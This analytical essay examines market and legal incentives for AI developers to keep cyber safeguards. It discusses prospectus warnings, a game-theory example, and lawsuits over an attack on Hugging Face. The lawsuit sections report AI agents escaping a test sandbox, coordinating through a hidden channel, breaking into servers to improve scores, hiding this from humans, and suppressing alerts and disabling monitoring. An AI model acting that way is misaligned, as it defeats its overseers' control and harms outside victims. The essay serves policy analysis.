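Business customers want a supplier they can trust with their systems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts them by emphasising safety. But a customer cares most about its own safety. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't delete the bank's records, but it has much less reason to pay for a classifier that stops strangers from attacking a hospital.

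Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI gave up a flagship release in the early stages of its IPO, which suggests that developers do not always put sales first. But few customers would want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Withholding a model that writes excellent exploits for whoever asks would be a harder test of the company's restraint, because that model does exactly what the paying customer wants. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

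Developers share part of their reputation, which weakens it as an incentive to maintain safeguards. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's model could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, Ortutay reports. A careless developer's rivals therefore bear some of the damage from its mistakes, even if they are careful themselves.

Anthropic's experience shows that the government can punish a developer both for weak safeguards and for strict limits on use. In June, the export controls on Fable 5 cut off every customer's access to the model, and Anthropic added a stricter classifier. Four months earlier, President Trump had said he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human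 extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk and that an appeals court upheld the designation in September. That dispute was not about hacking, but it gives developers a reason to hesitate before refusing a powerful customer.

Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but only for losses they cover. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

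Investors can also push companies to strengthen or weaken safeguards. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, sees failures by AI agents as a real investment risk because they could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. Mills expects public shareholders to press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors, which could clash with its safety commitments. Those shareholders won't be able to outvote the founders, though. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects. These arrangements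 protect careful founders from shareholder pressure, but they give outsiders little protection if the founders themselves decide that they must keep up with competitors.

### What Anthropic told investors about liability

Advocates of developer liability can point out that AI investors are already being warned about lawsuits. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of its agents, under an uncertain legal framework. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the claims could be large and that the company is unsure how well its contracts would protect it. Anthropic also says it would suffer if criminals used its models to cause damage or if its safeguards failed to stop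 them.

Investors can't tell from these warnings how likely Anthropic thinks such claims are. Shareholders may later sue a company that leaves a risk out of its prospectus, and listing too many risks has little downside, so lawyers have good reason to include agents and misuse whether the expected cost is $10 million or $10 billion. Anthropic's list of risks runs to more than 90 pages.

A prospectus covers the hospital's losses only if they might become Anthropic's losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for saying little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus addressed to the public. That would help a regulator or an insurer more than the hospital, which can't opt out of the risk of being hacked the way an investor can decline to buy shares.

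### Two companies in one market

Two developers might both weaken their safeguards even though neither wants that result. To see why, suppose companies A and B sell similar models, and each would earn $120 million a year if safeguards were free and nobody misused a model. All figures in this example are invented.

- Strong safeguards cost a company $20 million a year in computing, staff and delay.
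- If only one company has strong safeguards, refused customers take a further $20 million of profit from it to its rival.
- Each company with weak safeguards causes attacks that cost both companies $15 million, through bad publicity and new restrictions.

| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | A earns $100 million, B earns $100 million | A earns $65 million, B earns $125 million |
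| A has weak safeguards | A earns $125 million, B earns $65 million | A earns $90 million, B earns $90 million |

Whether B's safeguards are strong or weak, A earns $25 million more by weakening its own. B faces the same choice, so both weaken their safeguards and earn $90 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had kept them strong. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the victims' losses, which may be far larger than any amount in it.

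A common standard changes the result if breaking it costs a company more than the $25 million it gains. If company A had annual turnover of $1 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $30 million, which would deter A only if it expected the Commission to catch it and impose nearly the full amount. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to be able to prove more than 25 violations to deter A.

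**Liability** has the same effect if a company with weak safeguards expects to pay victims more than $25 million a year. If victims can trace so few attacks to a model that the company expects to pay only a tenth of the losses, strengthening its safeguards would save it money only if the weak ones caused more than $250 million of damage a year.

**Shared tests** aim to change which company customers choose. In the example, buyers move to the company with weaker safeguards because they notice refusals but can't see how well a safeguard stops attackers. If independent test results led enough business customers to prefer the company with stronger safeguards that it gained at least $6 million of profit from the other and lost none, each company would do better with strong safeguards whatever the other did. Because $20 million moves the other way in the original example, this requires about as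 large a change as the other two remedies do. It also requires customers to care about harm to strangers, or at least insurers and regulators to make them care.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The results can't show customers whether OpenAI is safer than its rivals, though, unless the rivals accept similar tests.

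The companies also compete year after year, which gives them some reason for restraint even without a regulator. Suppose A weakened its safeguards, and B discovered this after a year and did the same. A would gain $25 million in the first year and lose $10 million in each later one, so by the end of the fourth year it would be $5 million worse off than if it had kept its safeguards. But a company that expects the race to be over in two years won't take losses after that into account. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes using its models to build better models as the core of its business in its filing, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

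### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote a version of B's response into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to meet four conditions first:

- confirm rigorously that the overall landscape of risk has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
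- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. One reasonable argument for the provision is that refusals prevent few attacks once a model without safeguards offers the same help. The public acknowledgement also has some value, because a company that loosened its rules without one would be breaking its word.

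These conditions would still allow safeguards to weaken considerably over time. OpenAI would decide which safeguards are comparable and what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. If several developers had such provisions, each could cite the previous developer's adjustment to justify its own, and each adjustment might add little risk compared with the one before. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival is careless. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. If a competitor's equally dangerous model refused 20%, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 30% and still be more protective.

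California's SB 53 wouldn't prevent this, because it mostly holds developers to the frameworks they write themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it complies with California's law and the EU's code, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

It is unclear whether the 2026 rewrite will keep the provision. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but on 1 September it still classified Astra under the existing version and linked to the 2025 update, which contains the provision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company is still working on a framework for its new practices. No finished replacement seems to be public, so the 2025 wording is the latest available. OpenAI did not invoke the provision in its August statement, even though Kimi K3 had come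 out in July with much looser limits on writing exploits. Instead, OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards. That was an easy choice, however, because Kimi K3 was much less capable at hacking than the best American models.

Anthropic has also become more cautious about acting alone. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, dropped in February 2026 an earlier firm promise to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes Anthropic's view that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without industry-wide collective action. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it won't slow development on its own.

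This position is reasonable for measures that work only if every developer adopts them. If Anthropic paused for a year and nobody else did, an intruder could use a rival's new model. But it is a poor reason to skip measures that work even when only one developer adopts them. Anthropic continues to run a ransomware classifier on Fable, which stops people from using Fable to write ransomware even if it sends some of them to other models.

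Both companies now say they want collective limits. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasoning that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and notes that the exact threshold remains open. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. That could help decide when a check is due, but it wouldn't show whether a model's safeguards stop attackers. OpenAI has also promised to start on voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, and has asked governments for measures that "shift incentives". The two-company example suggests that OpenAI will need those government measures, because companies can easily agree on strong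 safeguards when both gain from them, but each still earns more by cheating if nobody is checking.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics suspect developers of describing their models as dangerous to make them sound powerful. The State of AI argues that Anthropic has given up little by talking of catastrophe, because such talk distinguishes it from its competitors while it builds the technology just as fast. The talk also attracts staff. Coxon, who joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, described the work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

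A company's warning about its models can serve its commercial interests and still be true. Outsiders have confirmed the abilities that matter most here. British government testers watched models take over a simulated network, and Mozilla has shipped fixes for flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped researchers find. The warnings have also hurt Anthropic's business, which suggests that advertising was not their only aim. The company's strict defaults annoyed paying customers, and the government shut down Anthropic's best model over a risk that the company had spent months describing.

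The State of AI adds that a company is legally answerable to investors for what it says in a prospectus, unlike in an advertisement. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its concerns. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. His reading counts against the simplest version of the marketing charge, which predicts that the filing would exaggerate the danger. It fits a subtler version, in which the company adjusts the strength of its warnings to suit its audience. Tests by people who don't work for the developer are the best way to address both versions.

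There is better evidence for the accusation of excluding rivals. Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly pass such requests to an older model, as it does with flagged cyber requests. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Anthropic's help pages list classifiers for rival model development and for copying its models alongside the one for biology. Anthropic also charges users for some requests that these classifiers block before the model has answered, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

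Anthropic could argue that refusing to help train language models might stop a competitor with weaker safeguards from building something more dangerous, but the refusal also affects competitors with stronger safeguards and researchers who have no product. It is useful to ask whether a company would want the same safeguard if it had no rivals. It would still have reason to block ransomware, but much less reason to refuse help with training a language model.

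### Distillation and Chinese developers

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a company acquire some of a rival's abilities without paying for all the research behind them. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The practice is widespread and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

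Distillation weakens safeguards because it copies a model's abilities without the classifiers and account monitoring around them. The copy may pick up some refusals from the original model's answers, but its new owner can train them away. Distillation also helps open-weight models catch up sooner, which leaves hospitals fewer months to install fixes.

The risk that competitors will copy a model by training on its answers gives developers a commercial reason to watch their customers closely. A company looking for thousands of accounts that are harvesting answers needs identity checks, usage records and ways to link banned users to new accounts, all of which also help it find criminals. Blocking answers that contain exploits also keeps them out of a copier's training data. This has limited benefit because much of a model's hacking skill comes from general programming, and no developer could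 refuse to help with programming and stay in business.

American developers and their allies often argue that strict domestic rules would drive customers to Chinese competitors. The argument has some merit for ordinary security work, because a security firm loses little by switching to a model like GLM-5.2, which refuses less, and intruders can switch too. Competition for this work pushes American companies to loosen rules that probably should be looser.

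The argument is much weaker for the abilities that separate the best closed models from the rest. No Chinese model today can do what Astra can against a well-defended network, so OpenAI loses fewer customers by restricting that ability to vetted users. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap suggests that this advantage won't last long for any one model. When a Chinese open-weight model reaches Astra's level, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to loosen Astra's limits and, if it has kept the 2025 provision, a written procedure for doing so.

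## What the first lawsuits over AI hacking can and cannot settle

A developer that expects to pay for attacks has a reason to keep its safeguards strong even when its rivals don't, but nobody knows yet how often American courts will make developers pay. The first two suits over AI hacking are both against OpenAI and concern an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents misbehaved autonomously, so even if OpenAI loses both cases, a hospital attacked by a person using a model would still have a good deal to prove against the model's developer. No court seems to have ruled in either suit by early December.

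### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It ran the test without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity in its public service. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get data that would help them score better.

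A complaint described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state says the attack took roughly two and a half days and 17,600 separate actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

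On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the research nonprofit METR published an independent one. Both sets of plaintiffs can therefore take much of their account from OpenAI's own report. The harder arguments will be about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and what the law required them to do.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but no negligence claim.

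The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it did neither well enough. Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. The specific allegation may be easier to prove, because courts often dismiss general claims about safety as sales talk, but whether a company had a monitoring system is a question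 of fact. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that nobody was monitoring these agents because the company had underestimated the model. That statement helps California show that the monitoring was missing, but it also helps OpenAI answer the charge that it knew how dangerous the test was.

A public nuisance is something, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices qualify because they could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's fears include agents interfering with power grids, hospital systems and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

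This looks like the more difficult of the two claims. The July attack hit one company, and nobody alleges that an OpenAI agent has shut down a power grid. But nuisance law can apply broadly in California. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes built before 1951, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was already on the walls, however, whereas Bonta has to persuade a court that the risk of another escape is itself a serious enough interference with public rights.

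Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing (his press release has "at least 80"). He describes some of the known incidents, including attacks on databases of widely used code, on a foreign government's health data and on OpenAI's own internal systems. If the number is right, the Hugging Face incident was not an isolated case. But the number alone doesn't show how serious the other incidents were, because an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have and a break-in at a health agency could each count as one loss of control. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to give him the details and "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena he served on 30 September.

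California wants four things from the court:

- an injunction requiring OpenAI to change how it works;
- abatement, meaning that OpenAI must remove the nuisance;
- disgorgement, meaning that it must give up profits it made through the alleged practices;
- civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, 80 of them would come to $400,000. Counting each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face the same way would bring the total to $88 million. Bonta could also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law, based on a count of individual pieces of misleading marketing. Disgorgement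 is harder to estimate, because an internal test generates no sales and the state would have to connect the test to profits OpenAI made elsewhere.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and kept working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models, which partly supports his first point. But that argument is awkward in court, because the more widely developers recognised the problem, the harder it becomes for any of them to call an escape unforeseeable. The court would still have to judge OpenAI by what developers knew when it ran the test, however, and most of those disclosures came afterwards.

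The new safeguards may help OpenAI more, because a court has less reason to order a company to stop something it has already stopped. Bonta responds that the trouble has continued. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York-based nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. CNBC reported that this seemed to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm its systems caused by going rogue, according to Constantin. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's main anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access.

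"Knowingly" is the difficult word. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", and that the agents did not try to tell any human. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court will probably want to know what people at OpenAI knew. LASST claims that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A person is wilfully blind if they suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it.

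The best support for that allegation is a sequence of dates, given in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), that LASST took largely from the published reports. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May. On 5 July OpenAI took offline an internal system that the agents had taken over, and two days later it resumed the tests. On 10 July agents began targeting Hugging Face. Resuming so soon looks reckless if staff understood on 5 July what the agents had been doing, but if they thought they had fixed an ordinary fault, it looks like a bad mistake, which would fall short of knowledge. The public account doesn't settle what staff understood, but OpenAI's internal messages from that week might.

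LASST may lose before anyone reads those messages. The anti-hacking statute lets a computer's owner sue, and the owner here is Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. LASST has therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge an unlawful business practice if they lost money or property because of it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI could reply that LASST already explains AI incidents as part of its work, so it lost nothing extra because of the hack. A judge who agreed could dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

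LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids that, but breaking a court order would expose OpenAI to punishment for contempt. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. An order that specified how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents would probably do more to bring about that change than one that repeats the statute. OpenAI calls the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

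The judge has little case law to draw on. On 5 August a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim that Perplexity's AI agents had broken the federal hacking law by covertly entering Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were working for human users, whereas nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. According to several law firms cited by Independent Tribune, no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

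### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out what would be OpenAI's most natural defence, that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative.

Developers can still use most other defences. They can argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, that their own conduct didn't cause the injury, or that other people share the blame. OpenAI could therefore argue that no careful company would have expected the agents to get out, but not that it isn't responsible because the agents chose to attack. The same engineer's testimony could support both arguments, so a judge may have to tell the jury which one it can consider.

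AB 316 also doesn't relieve LASST of having to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and denying knowledge is a different defense from blaming the AI. It is also unclear whose harm counts, because the law covers AI that allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff". The plaintiff in LASST's case lost some working hours, while Hugging Face, which lost control of its servers, isn't a party.

The law covers users as well as developers. If the hospital technician's agent strayed into a neighbouring clinic's network and the clinic sued the hospital in California for its losses, the hospital couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

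AB 316 matters much less when an intruder orders the attack, because the developer would then blame the intruder, which the law allows. A vaguer order would produce a mixed case. If the intruder told an agent to extort money from any badly defended organisation and the agent picked the hospital, the developer couldn't defend itself by pointing to the agent's choice of victim, but it could still point to the intruder's decision to send the agent.

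### Florida and the other inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI before the hack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, names the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and mainly concerns whether ChatGPT is safe for the public. On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

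Florida's claims are broader than California's. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability among ten counts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Of these, the hospital would be most likely to bring negligence and strict liability claims. A ruling on whether OpenAI owes the public a duty of care, or on whether a chatbot is a product, could therefore help or hurt the hospital, even though Florida's complaint did not concern hacking when the state filed it.

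Other officials have asked questions but have not yet sued over the hack. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), raised possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law. By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. At least eight states are suing OpenAI, but over what ChatGPT has told children and vulnerable adults.

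An investigation can end without any public finding. Its main value for victims of misuse may be the documents it brings out.

### Why the hospital would have more to prove

The Hugging Face attack presents about as simple a case against an AI developer as there could be, because OpenAI made nearly all the human decisions involved, whereas an intruder would make most of them in an attack on the hospital.

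| | Hugging Face | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agents running | OpenAI | The intruder |
| Why the safeguards didn't stop them | OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers | The intruder got past them or used a model without any |
| Who chose the target | The agents | The intruder |
| Who could have watched the agents | OpenAI | The developer, but only if it hosted the model |
| How the victim learns whose model it was | OpenAI announced it | Perhaps it never does |

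The hospital would first have to find out which model the intruder used. Hugging Face learned this within days because OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July.

The hospital would next have to prove that the developer had been careless. OpenAI chose to test its agents without classifiers, so a court can ask directly whether that choice was reasonable given how well OpenAI had contained them. In the hospital's case, the classifiers would normally have been on, and a successful jailbreak doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

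It would also have to show that the failure made a difference. Those agents would not have attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's test, but the intruder might have used GLM-5.2 to encrypt the hospital's records if OpenAI had refused him.

Finally, the developer would argue that the intruder's choice to commit the crime was an intervening cause. That defence has no counterpart in the Hugging Face cases, so neither San Francisco court will need to decide how far a developer is still to blame when a customer deliberately does wrong.

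### Violence planned with a chatbot

Courts will face that question sooner in a different kind of case. On 5 November James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning last year, sued OpenAI and Altman (Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'*, 2026). He alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his estranged wife's delusion that he was abusive, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police (Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*).

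Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the Gates case as the tenth homicide in under two years that someone has accused ChatGPT of helping with, although Gates survived. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

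Gates is in much the same position as the hospital. If his allegations are true, a user asked a model for help with a crime, the model gave it, and the user then chose to go ahead. OpenAI can therefore raise the same defence.

Gates's case is easier than the hospital's in some ways. He alleges that ChatGPT helped create his wife's wish to kill him, whereas a ransomware gang needs no encouragement. If a jury accepts that, her decision looks less like an independent act that breaks the causal link to OpenAI. He also knows which chatbot she allegedly used. And he claims a physical injury, which the law protects against more readily than financial loss. But the hospital might do better in one respect if an AI agent carried out the attack, because a person still has to carry out a murder plan that a chatbot writes.

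### Which rulings would reach misuse

A ruling on whether developers have a duty to warn would probably matter most. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. British Columbia's argument about warning the police is similar. If courts accepted that argument for chatbots, a hospital could claim that a developer whose reviewers had seen an agent inside the hospital's network should have warned the hospital.

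Such a duty would need limits. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests, a developer that had to warn a possible victim about every flag would send about a hundred false alarms for each real one and reveal a lot of honest customers' work. A duty that began only after a human reviewer had found good evidence of an attack would be much more workable, though it might tempt a developer to employ fewer reviewers.

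A victory for Gates might not help the hospital, either. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for lost income alone, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A court could hold that OpenAI owes a duty to people whom its users physically harm and still reject a claim for the cost of restoring encrypted records.

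A ruling on foreseeability would only partly apply to misuse cases. Bonta points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If a court relied on those warnings, or on OpenAI's own tests of how well its models can hack, the hospital could use the same reasoning, because both concern what the model can do regardless of who directs it. If the court relied on what happened between 26 May and 7 July, the ruling would have little bearing on misuse, because a company can't infer that a customer is planning extortion from signs that agents are escaping from a laboratory. And since California hasn't claimed negligence, the state could win without the court deciding exactly what OpenAI should have foreseen.

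Bonta's claim about misleading statements is the one that applies most clearly to misuse. If a court can punish OpenAI for describing monitoring that it didn't carry out, it can also punish a developer that says it blocks ransomware but quietly switches the classifier off. Florida makes a related argument and wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a commentary by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit. Companies might respond by promising less, but large developers can't promise nothing, because California already requires them to publish safety frameworks.

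This would help the public more than it would help the hospital. A state can seek penalties for a misleading statement without showing that anyone believed it, but a private plaintiff usually has to show that it relied on the statement and lost something as a result. That would be hard for the hospital, which never chose OpenAI's model and may never have read about its safeguards.

Other parts of the two cases would have little effect on misuse. The hospital would not benefit from a ruling on how well a test environment must contain its agents, whether an agent's written reasoning counts as its developer's knowledge, or whether LASST can sue over its lost hours. A broad reading of AB 316 would help the hospital only if an agent had gone beyond its orders. Even the nuisance claim may not help much in misuse cases, because California's lead-paint ruling depended on companies having promoted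 a use they knew to be dangerous, and no major developer promotes its model for extortion.

These rulings could take years to bind any other court. A San Francisco trial judge's decision doesn't set a precedent, even in California, unless an appeals court takes up the case and publishes its opinion. OpenAI could also settle, which would leave every legal question open. A settlement might still require the company to report losses of control or submit to outside checks. Bonta could also ask for terms that cover misuse of its public models, which a judge deciding only the Hugging Face claims would have less reason to order.
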